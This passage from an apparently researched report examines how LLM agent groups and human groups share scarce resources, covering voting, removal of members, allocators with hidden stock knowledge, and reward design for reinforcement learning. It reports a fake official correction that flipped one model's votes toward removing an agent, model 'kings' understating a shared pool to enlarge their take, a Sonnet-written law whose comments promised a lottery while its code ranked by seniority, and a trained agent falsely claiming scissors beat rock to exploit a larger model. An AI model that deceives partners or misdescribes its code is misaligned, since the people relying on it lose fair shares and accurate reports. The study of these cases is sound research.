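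The note about sacrifice also promised that hard choices would "be rewarded at the end of the game", so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Still, neither figure can be taken as the model's own view of sacrifice. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, but their votes differed greatly from one note to another. Averaged over the three levels of scarcity, telling voters that a removed agent would die reduced their support for removing another agent by only 10 points.

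False claims can shift an agent's vote more. Rehm searched for a message that would change the vote of one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, when the lake was full and there was no reason to remove anyone. A fake official correction claiming that the lake was failing and that the victim had consented raised approval of the removal from 3 of 40 votes to 37. An agent should therefore check that a shortage is real before it supports cutting anyone off.

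The agents in this game give up their own place, but a user's agent that volunteers gives up its user's food or water. A sentence in its instructions does not give it the right to do that. It should tell the user what the group is asking for and let the user answer. Until then, it should state the user's minimum need accurately and defend it.

### Extended reasoning and a stocked treasury

Rehm changed one thing at a time under fatal scarcity to see what would help. In one version, the models reasoned at length before proposing and voting. In another, the treasury began with 100 tons. In a third, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. The last column is calculated from Rehm's averages.

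| Version | Intact survival | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Agents left in those runs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.8 |
| One agent decides | 15.0% | 27.5% | 1.7 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 2.2 |
| Treasury of 100 tons | 27.5% | 32.5% | 4.3 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each had 11 successful runs out of 40, but the results were very different. With extended reasoning, the agents passed nearly three times as many laws per run, including more removals, and they removed at least one agent in every successful run. With the treasury, all five agents remained in ten of the 11 successful runs, and hardly any agents proposed a removal.

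Reasoning made the agents more willing to remove others when it would help, but it didn't make them good at removing as few as possible. Runs with extended reasoning that reached the end had an average of 2.2 agents left, though the lake could have fed four. Acting early may also help. All seven runs that first removed an agent in the opening three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that waited until the second half. Rehm warns that groups able to act early may have been healthier anyway.

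### Should a removal count as a success?

A community can count as intact even after removing some of its members, because Rehm's measure counts starvation as failure but not deliberate removal, which the study records separately. In the only intact run under ordinary voting, a group of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed a law that removed four of its five members, including the law's author. The law's comments described a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The remaining agent fished alone to the end, and the run counts the same as one that fed all five.

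If a lake can feed only four of a group's five members, a group that chooses one member to leave does better than one that argues until everyone starves. A measure that required all five to be fed would give both groups zero. Leaving may also do little harm, if it means that a company moves its work to another server.

But a removed agent that has nowhere else to fish is no better off than one that starved. A developer who trained agents to raise this score would also be rewarding them for removing members, since a smaller group is easier to feed. A better measure would compare the number of members who had enough in each round with the most the resource could have supported. By that measure, the lone Sonnet agent finished with one member fed out of a possible four. Starvation and removal should still be reported separately because they call for different remedies.

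### Who should go without

Medicine has the most developed thinking about shortage, because doctors regularly have fewer organs or intensive-care beds than patients who need them. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) assesses eight principles and concludes that none is enough alone. Unlike an organ, a catch of fish can be divided, but the two cases are similar when a share below the minimum need is nearly worthless.

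The table applies five positions to the lake that yields 28 tons for five fishers who need 7 each.

| Position | What an allocator would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Draw one fisher to go without, and give the others 7 tons each | Ignores every difference between them |
| Rotation | Leave out a different fisher each month | Fails if nobody can live through a month without fish |
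| Greatest need | Serve the worst-off first, so that the fisher with the most food in store goes without | Ignores how much good the fish will do, and penalises saving |
| Greatest total benefit | Leave out the fisher whose share feeds the fewest people | Can sacrifice the same person every time |
| Nobody excluded | Give everyone something and find the missing 7 tons elsewhere | Leaves all five short if there is nothing elsewhere |

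**Lottery.** A draw gives each fisher the same four-in-five chance. It is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt. Persad and colleagues accept it as one part of a larger system, but object to drawing lots between someone who would gain 40 years of life and someone who would gain four months. They reject first come, first served because it favours people with the money, information and connections to get to the front, though it is often treated as a natural lottery. Among AI agents, first come, first served would favour the one with the fastest network connection.

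Under **rotation**, each fisher still gets 28 tons over five months, as under equal division, but in any given month four of them have enough. Taking turns has a good record in irrigation. *Flexible water allocations and rotational delivery combined adapt irrigation systems to drought* (Cody, 2018) compared 60 farmer-run systems in Colorado during the 2011 to 2014 drought, using satellite measurements of crop growth on more than 6,700 fields. Crop growth differed least between the start and end of a canal where farmers both took turns and adjusted each other's allocations in dry periods. Taking turns sends the canal's full flow to one farmer at a time, which pushes water to the far end and, as in Valencia, lets the next farmer in line watch for theft. The farmers had chosen their own rules, so other differences between the systems may explain some of this result. Cody also found that other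 combinations of rules did better in some conditions.

**Giving priority to the greatest need** suits a short emergency, and Valencia's farmers do this in a severe drought. Persad and colleagues argue that in a lasting shortage, such as that of donor organs, treating the sickest patient first takes the organ from someone who is less ill today but will be just as ill later. They also point out that treatment often works worst for the sickest.

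**Greatest total benefit.** An allocator would try to keep as many people as possible above the minimum. This is hard to argue with when everything else is equal, which it usually isn't. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten, and find no clear answer. They propose combining the number of lives and years saved with priority for younger people, a lottery, and, in some public emergencies, priority for people whose work saves others. On the lake, that last priority might protect the only fisher who can repair the boats.

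A group can get through a shortage without excluding anyone if it can cut part of each member's use instead. The *zanjeras*, irrigation communities in the northern Philippines that Ostrom describes, often give every farmer one plot in each of several sections of land, from the top of the canal to the bottom. In a dry year, they leave the bottom section without water. Everyone loses the same part of their land, and the remaining plots get enough water for a crop. The community also compensates its officials with plots at the end of the canal, which gives them a reason to get water that far. A computing service could do much the same by pausing every customer's least urgent jobs, instead of slowing all jobs until none finish on time.

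The right principle may also depend on how severe the shortage is. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models triage, the sorting of patients when there isn't enough care for all. Its rule favours the worst-off while people are doing fairly well and shifts towards the greatest total benefit as conditions get worse. Hospitals make this shift in a crisis, as Italy's did with intensive-care beds. But the people in greatest need then lose their priority when they depend on it most, so a group should agree in advance on when to make the shift.

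An allocator can't decide who gets what by copying human opinion. Research reviewed in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) shows that people disagree and hesitate a great deal in experiments on who should get a kidney. The allocator also shouldn't rely on a language model's default preferences. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) finds that models put equal distribution ahead of benefit to patients, a preference that would leave each of the five fishers with 5.6 tons.

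The group sharing the lake could defensibly cut all use above the minimum first, then draw on any reserve, then take turns for as long as people can safely wait. If someone must still go without altogether, a lottery among those with similar claims is the easiest method to justify to the loser. The group should choose the method while the lake is full.

### Saving before the shortage

A treasury helped keep all five agents alive in ten runs, which is a good reason to build reserves. With a reserve, the group can decide how to share what it has saved, which is much easier than deciding who should go without.

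The agents could have built up much of a reserve themselves. Under fatal scarcity, the lake's capacity falls from 100 tons to 85, then 70, then 56. Because a smaller lake takes fewer fish to fill, the group could catch 57.5, 50 and 42 tons in the first three rounds and still have a full lake in the fourth. That is 44.5 tons more than five agents need to eat. If the fish can be stored, this surplus covers the later deficit of 7 tons a round for six rounds. It would have been lost if left in the water, because the shrinking lake could not hold it.

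Agents don't seem to save for shortages unprompted. Nearly all of Rehm's groups failed under duress, where saving was the only solution. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' most demanding condition, the households' requests averaged 1.21 times the reserve's peak regrowth in the first half of the run, when the reserve was at its fullest. An allocator should therefore set aside part of the yield by rule in good months, taking it only from what users receive above their minimum. The savings target is the expected monthly deficit multiplied by the number of bad months the group wants to survive.

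But a reserve alone is not enough. Rehm's treasury held 100 tons, and five agents would have been only 63 tons short over the nine lean rounds, yet 29 of 40 runs still failed. The agents took more than the sustainable catch in 57% of rounds, the same as without a treasury, and five of the eight models never had an intact run. The treasury released nothing until the agents passed a law to distribute it, and GPT-5.4 Nano's groups never proposed one. Mistral Small 4 passed such a law, but the law's program credited hungry agents without taking the fish out of the treasury, so the simulator cancelled every transfer. The simulator's test of the law missed the mistake because nobody was hungry at the time. Whoever writes the rule for distributing a reserve should test it on a simulated shortage before a real one comes.

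Saving has drawbacks. Batteries lose charge, stored food spoils, and users give up something now for a bad year that may not come. A reserve also can't end a permanent shortage. If the group draws 7 tons a round from a reserve of 100 tons, it lasts 14 rounds. Before it runs out, the group has to find another source, reduce what it needs, or help someone make a living elsewhere.

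## Power over the resource: who sets the rules and who knows the true stock

Whoever declares a shortage or releases a reserve has power over everyone who depends on the resource. The five fishers on the lake have had equal power so far. Suppose one of them gains three advantages:

- **He acts last.** The other four take 10 tons each from a full lake, and he sees that 60 tons are left before he chooses. If he takes too much, they can't respond until the next month.
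- **He has no cap.** He may take all 60 tons, and then there is no fishing next month.
- **He alone knows the stock.** He announces that the full lake holds only 60 tons. The others work out that five fishers can safely take 30 tons from such a lake, so they catch 6 tons each. That leaves 76 tons, and he can catch 26 and still leave the 50 that refill the lake.

The lie earns him 16 extra tons a month without harming the stock, so anyone who checked only whether the fish were surviving would find nothing wrong.

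An allocator often has all three advantages, usually for good reasons. It has to see everyone's requests before it can divide the resource, it needs some freedom to deal with emergencies, and having one system collect all the meter readings is cheaper. The allocator has no use for the resource, but its operator might. For example, a company that rents out computing capacity and runs its own jobs on the same machines would gain if its allocator understated how much capacity was available.

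### Four games with one pool

Borah built a simulation called SovSim to find out what these advantages do to groups of language models. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for 12 months. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. They can therefore take $60 a month from a full pool forever. A player earns $1 for every $3 taken, plus a quarter of whatever is left in the pool. The game with equal players, described earlier, is one of four:

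| Game | Order of play | Most the last player can take | Who knows the size of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | All four at once | $30, like everyone else | Everyone |
| Boss | Three workers, then the boss, who sees what they took | $30, like everyone else | Everyone |
| King | Three peasants, then the king, who sees what they took | Everything that is left | Everyone |
| King who announces the stock | The king states a figure, the peasants take, then the king takes | Everything that is left | Only the king |

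The next table shows how many of each model's five runs lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who announces the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
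| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All, out of 55** | **52** | **36** | **15** | **7** |

GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run with equal players or a boss, but in none with a king. Its bosses took about $30 a month, twice an equal share of the sustainable amount, while the workers took about $9 each. The total was about $57, just under what the pool could sustain. The pool lasted because the cap kept the boss from taking more than $30 and the workers took less to compensate.

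GPT-5's kings took slightly less than its bosses in the first month, about $26. But the peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 64% of their choices, compared with 8% for the workers. Many reasoned that holding back was pointless when nothing limited the king. Uncapped power can therefore do damage before anyone uses it, because the others lose their reason to conserve.

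### Greedy or short-sighted?

A selfish king has good reason to preserve the pool. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, as GPT-4o's did, and leave $84. If the king takes it all, he earns $28 and the game ends. If he takes $24, he earns $8 plus $15 from his quarter of the remaining $60, or $23 in all, and the pool is full again next month. Emptying the pool earns him $5 more that month but loses him about $23 in every later month, so he should wait until the last month to do it.

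GPT-4o's kings did almost exactly that, taking $15 to $20 a month until the eleventh month and about $75 in the twelfth. They explained that they no longer needed to consider sustainability. Mistral's and Gemma's kings took everything in the first month. GPT-4o-mini's kings took nearly everything, although the same model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test. Most of these failures look more like short-sightedness than calculated exploitation, as with the households that drained their energy reserve. The instructions may have encouraged this short-sightedness, since they give a formula for the payoff "this month" and set no goal for the whole year.

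The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to have caused these results, which hardly changed when Borah tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral labels instead.

Borah ran each game only five times and turned off the models' random variation, so several models played all five runs identically. This makes the evidence weaker than five varied runs would be. With more variation, GPT-4o's record under a king fell from five runs out of five to four. The players also could not talk to or punish each other, as real users might. Most importantly, these kings earned money by taking from the resource, while an allocator need not have any share of its own. The results are therefore a better guide to an allocator whose operator also draws on the resource than to an independent one.

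### People in the same roles

Borah took the roles and payoffs from an experiment in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), in which 280 students played in 70 groups of four. Each group played only once, for real money, and nobody knew who else was in their group. In the common-pool games, a group would earn $120 in total if nobody took anything and $40 if everyone took as much as they could.

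Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals, but groups with a king earned significantly less and came close to Hardin's tragedy of the commons. The peasants also held back less than equal players did. So the cap was decisive for people too, and it removed nearly all the harm of letting one player go last, which it did not do for several of the models.

The students also played versions in which the shared fund started empty and players paid into it from their own money. The possible payoffs were the same, yet kings took an average of only $0.63 from what the others had contributed. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) likewise reports that unequal power does more damage when people take from a common pool than when they contribute to one. People with power may feel freer to take what nobody present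 has paid for, which is worrying for lakes and aquifers.

GPT-4o's kings appear to have been far more restrained than human kings. They took $17.40 in the first month, while human kings probably took about $48 on average. Borah concludes that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones because he compares $17.40 with a human average of $18.16, but he seems to have misread that figure. It comes from Cox, Ostrom and Walker's graph, which shows $30 minus the king's take, so $18.16 appears to be what human kings took beyond the first $30. The restraint of GPT-4o's kings is less impressive than it sounds, since they had 11 more months to protect, while the students who played the human kings had no later months to consider.

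### When only the king knows the stock

In the fourth game, the king announced a false figure in 108 of 115 months. Kings from five of the six models in this analysis mostly understated the pool, which led the peasants to take less and left more for the king. The king had been told in its instructions that the announced value "does not need to match the true pool value", and the peasants had been warned of this, so the result doesn't show that the models lie unprompted.

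For those six models, the lies had a clearer effect on who got the money than on how long the pool lasted. The king's share of what the peasants left rose from 56% in the ordinary king game to 65%, and the Gini coefficient of earnings rose from about 0.11 to 0.21. Average survival fell from 4.5 months to 3.8, which could be due to chance.

But most of these pools collapsed within four months even under an honest king, so false figures could not shorten their survival by much. Borah later tested Gemini-3.1-Flash, which was left out of this comparison. Its pools lasted all 12 months under an ordinary king but only three under a king who could misstate the stock. False figures can evidently ruin a resource that would otherwise have survived.

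Spotting the lie isn't enough to save the pool either. In a separate test, o4-mini correctly judged every announcement, but its pools still lasted only 1.2 months on average. Peasants who know the figure is false still don't know the true one, and they can't stop the king.

For a real allocator, the remedy is to separate measuring the stock from dividing the yield. If another body measures the stock and publishes its readings, the allocator can't invent a shortage to enlarge its favourites' shares. Independent measurement also gives an auditor something to check. The allocator can still act last, provided that it has a cap of its own. The cap should limit both the total it may release and the amount any one user, including its operator, may receive.

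### Do people follow rules better when they choose them?

Many researchers who study the commons think users should have a say in setting those caps. Users know local conditions and are harmed by bad rules. They may also be more willing to obey a rule they helped write, which is the easiest of these points to test.

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites Bardhan's field research, which found that farmers break irrigation rules less often when they have written the rules themselves. But villages that write their own rules may be more cooperative to begin with, or may write better rules.

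Dal Bó and colleagues designed an experiment to rule out both explanations:

1. Groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40 each, while a lone defector earned 60 and left the other player with 10.
2. Everyone voted on whether to fine lone defectors 12 points, which would cut their earnings from 60 to 48.
3. The computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it didn't, it imposed the fine or left it out at random.
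4. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their vote or the computer had decided this. Then they played ten more rounds.

This allowed a comparison of people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and who differed only in whether their group had chosen it. The fine's effect on cooperation was 40% larger when the group had chosen it.

The fine alone is a weak incentive. With it, a player earns 2 points more by cooperating than by defecting if the other player cooperates, but 30 points less if the other defects. A player therefore gains by cooperating only if the other is more than 30/32, or about 94%, likely to cooperate. A vote might help by showing people that others want to cooperate, but Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that such information does not explain the effect.

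Voting doesn't always help. *The Democracy Effect*, a later working paper, confirms the result in the same data with a different method. But it finds no such effect in another experiment, where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. On a shared lake, each fisher's income depends on what the others do, so the first experiment is the closer match. Neither experiment tested whether an AI agent keeps a rule better because it voted for it.

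### Electing whoever is in charge

Users can also choose the person or system that decides for them. In Hamman, Weber and Woon's *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected one member to set everyone's contribution to a shared good. Elected leaders generally made everyone contribute in full, mainly because groups chose public-spirited leaders and replaced those who fell short.

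Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. Four candidates, whose instructions range from altruistic to competitive, each propose a policy for the month, and the other agents vote. Only the winner sees what everyone caught and how much is left, and the winner then writes a report that may be false. Rival candidates can challenge the report once the earlier figures come out. Elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6% and the group's total harvest by 55.4%, and the agents mostly elected candidates instructed to maximise the group's reward.

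These leaders had much less power than Borah's kings. Each agent still chose its own catch, and the leader had no right to take what was left. The study therefore supports elections when leaders have limited powers and the figures are eventually disclosed. It doesn't show that an election would restrain a ruler who can take everything.

### Three objections to letting users decide

Users meet too slowly to vote on every withdrawal, and the lake may be empty before they agree. They can instead vote on the rule in advance, as Valencia's farmers did for droughts, and let an allocator apply it every minute.

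A majority can use its votes to take most of the resource. Three of the five fishers could vote to give themselves 15 tons each and the other two 2.5 each, which would be democratic and wouldn't exhaust the lake. Hamman and colleagues saw this happen in some groups, where a bare majority lived off everyone else's contributions. A minimum share that a simple majority can't take away protects the minority, and so does a right to appeal to someone outside the group. If AI agents vote, each user should have one vote however many agents they run. Otherwise, the richest user could buy a majority by running more agents.

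The hardest objection is that future users have no vote. If all five fishers are impatient enough to prefer emptying the lake, more participation doesn't help, because they all want the same thing. The group needs a minimum stock that an ordinary vote can't lower, such as 50 tons of fish left in the lake, and somebody with the authority to enforce it. That gives an outsider some power over the users, which Ostrom warned against when outsiders know little about local conditions. Enforcing a minimum is a fairly safe power to hand over, because it doesn't involve deciding who gets the fish.

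Even a fair vote leaves some power with whoever prepares it. Rehm points out that somebody must decide who may propose rules, which changes are allowed, how to settle disagreements and what voters see. Rehm's agents approved removing a member far more readily when the ballot described it as a future emergency measure. An AI that drafts the options and summarises them for busy users could steer the result without casting a vote, so users need a way to put their own proposals on the ballot.

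### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

A developer could have a computer search for the best rules instead of having the agents meet to set them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared the two approaches in groups of six language-model agents. In some groups, the agents started without rules, proposed amendments every ten turns and adopted them by majority vote. Other groups received fixed rules that an automated search had developed by testing many versions.

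In one of the three games, each agent got 10 tokens a round and could put some of them into a shared pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing the fixed rules. At 0.75, each contributed token loses a quarter of its value. The score in the table combines productivity, survival and the absence of free-riding, and can reach about 0.60.

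| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, as in the search | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search produced the best rules for the conditions it was run under. These rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to pay to punish anyone who gave less. When the multiplier was 0.75, the agents kept following them even though this now made the group poorer, and they did worse than agents with no rules. The agents that voted could see the multiplier and adapted their rules to it.

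In 30 runs across the three games, no voting group proposed that agents pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues think a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules against its own members. But one of the voted rules they quote is a 5% penalty for contributing too little, so the agents did not reject penalties altogether.

The evidence comes from a single model, and none of the games has a stock that can run out. The danger of a fixed rule still applies to the lake. "Take 10 tons each" is the best rule when the stock is 100 tons, but it is ruinous once the stock has fallen to 56.

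Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that a search drafts the rules and the agents amend them as conditions change. For an allocator that serves people, the developer could use simulations to find a good rule and state it in plain words, and the users could adopt or reject it. The players in Koster and colleagues' flower game preferred the rule that somebody could explain to them. The rule should specify the conditions it was designed for, such as a range of regrowth rates, and a more cautious rule should replace it when measurements fall outside those conditions.

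### Who can overrule the allocator

All of these results come from games rather than from systems that already divide real water, grid capacity or computing time, so they don't show who sets such a system's objective in practice or who can stop it. Users of a real system should be able to look up both in the operator's published documents, along with who measures the stock and whether the operator's own use counts towards the caps.

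The power to overrule an allocator needs limits too, because an official who can change any decision after everyone else has acted is in the king's position. A single official should be able to stop a withdrawal above the agreed limit immediately, since the group can release the water later if the official was wrong. Raising the limit should take several people and a published reason, because the group can't recover what users have already consumed. A cut that would take someone below their minimum need should require the same safeguards as raising the limit.

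## Training agents to use shared resources sustainably

A group can cap how much an agent takes, and a developer can also train the agent so that it rarely tries to take too much. In reinforcement learning, the developer does this mainly by choosing the reward, the number that scores each action. For a fishing agent, catching an extra ton can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the reward counts only the agent's catch or the whole group's.

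### One extra ton under four rewards

Suppose the lake is full, four fishers catch 10 tons each, and the fifth chooses between 10 and 11. The extra ton costs the group two tons next month, and the five split that loss equally. Researchers have tried four main kinds of reward:

- **Own catch.** The fisher gains 0.6 tons over the two months, so he takes the extra ton.
- **The group's total catch.** The group gains one ton and loses two, so he leaves it in the water.
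- **Own catch minus a penalty for inequality.** He ends up one ton ahead of everyone else, and the penalty is that lead multiplied by a weight, β.
- **Own catch mixed with universalization.** A part of the reward, 1 − κ, depends on what he really gets. The rest, κ, depends on what he would get if everyone did the same. If all five take 11 tons, each gains one ton now and loses two next month.

| Reward | Effect of the extra ton on his score | He holds back if | With 64 fishers, he holds back if |
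|---|---|---|---|
| Own catch | +0.6 | Never | Never |
| Group's total catch | −1 | Always | Always |
| Inequality penalty | 0.6 − β | β is above 0.6 | β is above 0.97 |
| Universalization | 0.6 − 1.6κ | κ is above 0.375 | κ is above 0.49 |

The rewards differ more when the other four overfish. If they take 12 tons each, the group's total is highest when the fifth takes only 2 tons, because that leaves the 50 tons needed to refill the lake. The fifth gives up 8 tons, which allows the others to keep overfishing.

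The inequality penalty lets him take 12 tons as well, since he is then no further ahead than anyone else. A worse problem is that five fishers who take 20 tons each and empty the lake are not penalized, because the penalty depends only on how the fishers compare with each other, not on the stock.

Universalization takes the stock into account, but part of it doesn't depend on what the others actually do. If they are about to empty the lake, taking the extra ton doesn't reduce the fifth fisher's later catch, and he takes it only if κ is below 0.5. A weight between 0.375 and 0.5 would therefore make him hold back while the others do, and stop holding back when they are about to empty the lake. With 64 fishers, that range shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.5, which is too narrow to aim for.

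### Learners that strip the commons

Researchers observed the effects of the first reward years before they trained language models on it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues had learning programs collect apples in a video game. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and an area picked bare stayed bare until the game restarted. Each program learned only from the apples it collected itself.

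A program that had a small map to itself learned to harvest apples sustainably. Groups of programs went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 games, they wandered clumsily and the apples stayed plentiful. In the second, they got good at finding apples and stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

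The harvest recovered from about the 1,500th game because the programs learned to fire a beam at their rivals that removed them for 25 steps, which left fewer programs harvesting at any moment. They had not learned restraint, but a developer who looked only at the total harvest could not have known that. Without the beam, the groups harvested much less sustainably. When only one of twelve programs had the beam, it took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more than they did.

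Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added a dislike of inequality to a similar game with five players:

reward = own apples − α × (average lead of the others over me) − β × (average lead of me over the others)

The first average counts anyone who isn't ahead as 0, and the second counts anyone who isn't behind as 0. The researchers call α envy and β guilt. Players collect apples at different moments, so the formula compares running totals in which apples count for less as they get older.

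Guilt improved the harvest only slightly. Envy improved it much more, even when only one of the five players had it. Players could pay 1 point to fine another player 50, and the envious player fined those who overharvested. The group kept its apples but lost a huge number of points to fines. In a second game, somebody had to clean a river before apples would grow. Guilt worked better there, but only when most players had it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

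Delaying the envy and guilt signals eliminated the benefit. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward, but its harm comes much later, and a learning program has difficulty connecting the two. Inequality helped because it appeared as soon as an agent took too much.

### Why a shared reward gets harder in large groups

Rewarding every agent for the group's total avoids the conflict between the agent and the group, but each agent then has to work out how much it contributed to that total. Suppose each fisher's catch varies randomly by about 5 tons. In a group of five, the combined catch of the other fishers varies by about 10 tons, and in a group of 200 it varies by about 70. One fisher's extra ton is hard to detect in the group of five and nearly impossible to detect in the group of 200.

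Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same problem when they rewarded simple learning programs for the group's average catch. The setting that had preserved the lake with five programs emptied it in the first month with 200, and another setting made it last 5.4 months. Their Kant-Q method avoids the problem when the programs have a common seed, because each program learns as if it were choosing for everyone.

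### Language models that learn to grab

Language models start out with habits from human text, many of them cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits survive reinforcement learning. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

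In the most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. They send each other one message, then both claim a number of coins. If they claim more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to their claim. The pair earns the most when both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, which averages 50 points per player per round. When both claim all ten coins, the average is 27.5.

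When each model learned only from its own score, all of them became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin. The ordinary training method produced this greed in models that had not been told to be greedy and were not malicious to begin with.

Piche and colleagues then tried two other methods with a Qwen model. One rewarded both players for their combined score. The other was Advantage Alignment, which is explained below. The table shows the average points per round when the trained agents played each other.

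| Agent learned from | Partner learned from | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed score | Summed score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed score | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of all agents' scores did almost perfectly when paired with each other. They did worse with a greedy partner, earning less than greedy agents earn when paired with each other, like the fisher who takes 2 tons while his neighbours take 12. A developer can safely use a summed reward only if it controls every agent in the group.

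### Advantage Alignment, term by term

An advantage measures how much better a player did from a given round onwards than in other games with the same random draws. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second part:

credit = A + b × d × B × (d × A₁ + d² × A₂ + …)

- **A** is the agent's own advantage in this round.
- **B** is the partner's advantage in this round. It is positive if the partner did better than usual.
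- **The bracket** adds up the agent's own advantages one round ago, two rounds ago and so on. The discount factor d makes recent rounds count more. The sum is positive if the agent has been doing well.
- **b** sets the strength of the added part. Piche and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 2.

The added part is positive when B and the bracket have the same sign. It favours helping the partner after things have gone well and hurting the partner after they have gone badly. Suppose b is 1, d is 0.9, and the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was either +2 or −2. A generous move now takes 1 from the agent and gives the partner 3, while a greedy move does the opposite.

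| | Credit for a generous move | Credit for a greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier round went well | −1 + 4.86 = 3.86 | 1 − 4.86 = −3.86 |
| The earlier round went badly | −1 − 4.86 = −5.86 | 1 + 4.86 = 5.86 |

The agent therefore learns something close to tit for tat, a strategy in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. When the researchers set b to 0, the agents ended up acting greedily in every run.

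They also trained new agents to beat the already trained ones. The new agents couldn't exploit Advantage Alignment and learned to cooperate with it instead. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they set to reason only briefly, a new agent steadily increased its earnings at the larger model's expense. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

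The method isn't dependable yet. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in constant greed. If those two earned 27.5 points a round, the other six averaged about 46. A different model, Olmo3, began producing malformed text in all three runs with the same settings. All the successes came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. The trained agents also took advantage of partners who always cooperated, so a user with an overly trusting agent could lose out.

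The formula allows for only one partner, which is a more basic obstacle for the lake. If one of five fishers takes too much and another responds by taking more, this also punishes the three who kept to the limit and speeds up the collapse. A group needs a response that penalizes only the offender, such as restitution or a short exclusion. Training also requires using each agent's score to update the other. One company can do that with its own agents, but competitors would have to share their data.

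### Seven agents and six patches of apples

None of the three games has a stock that can run out. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) trained language models on a game that does, Commons Harvest, which is a later version of the apple game. Seven agents share six patches for 400 steps. Apples grow back on a patch only while at least one apple is left there.

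Each agent picks from a short list of currently possible actions, such as eating a nearby apple, and ordinary code carries out the choice. All seven agents receive the same reward, the group's total number of apples. Each has its own small set of trainable weights, so they can learn different roles.

Before training, the models had destroyed all six patches by about step 200. After training, about 2.5 patches were still alive at step 400, and roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. The number of apples rose from 76.7 to 98.3. Mao and Perrault describe this reward as nearly flat, but it is a 28% increase. Even that understates the change, because the game ends at step 400 and the reward leaves out the apples that living patches could have kept producing for as long as the agents spared them.

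The group still lost more than half its patches, so the result is progress but not sustainable use. The division of labour may also be a problem. If the same two agents always harvest, this suits a company that owns all seven and pools the apples, but it would be bad for seven users with one agent each.

A high reward can also hide a lack of cooperation. In a cooking game from the same study, two agents delivered plenty of soup, but one did nearly all the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. When the researchers changed the kitchen so that neither could finish a soup alone, the agents learned to work together.

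Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen behavior a model already tries, so a model that never leaves fish in the water can't learn from rewards that doing so is beneficial. In a river-cleaning game without the menu, a model fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions, often in the wrong direction, and never turned to face the dirt. Training raised the figure to 98.4%, but the group still earned nothing.

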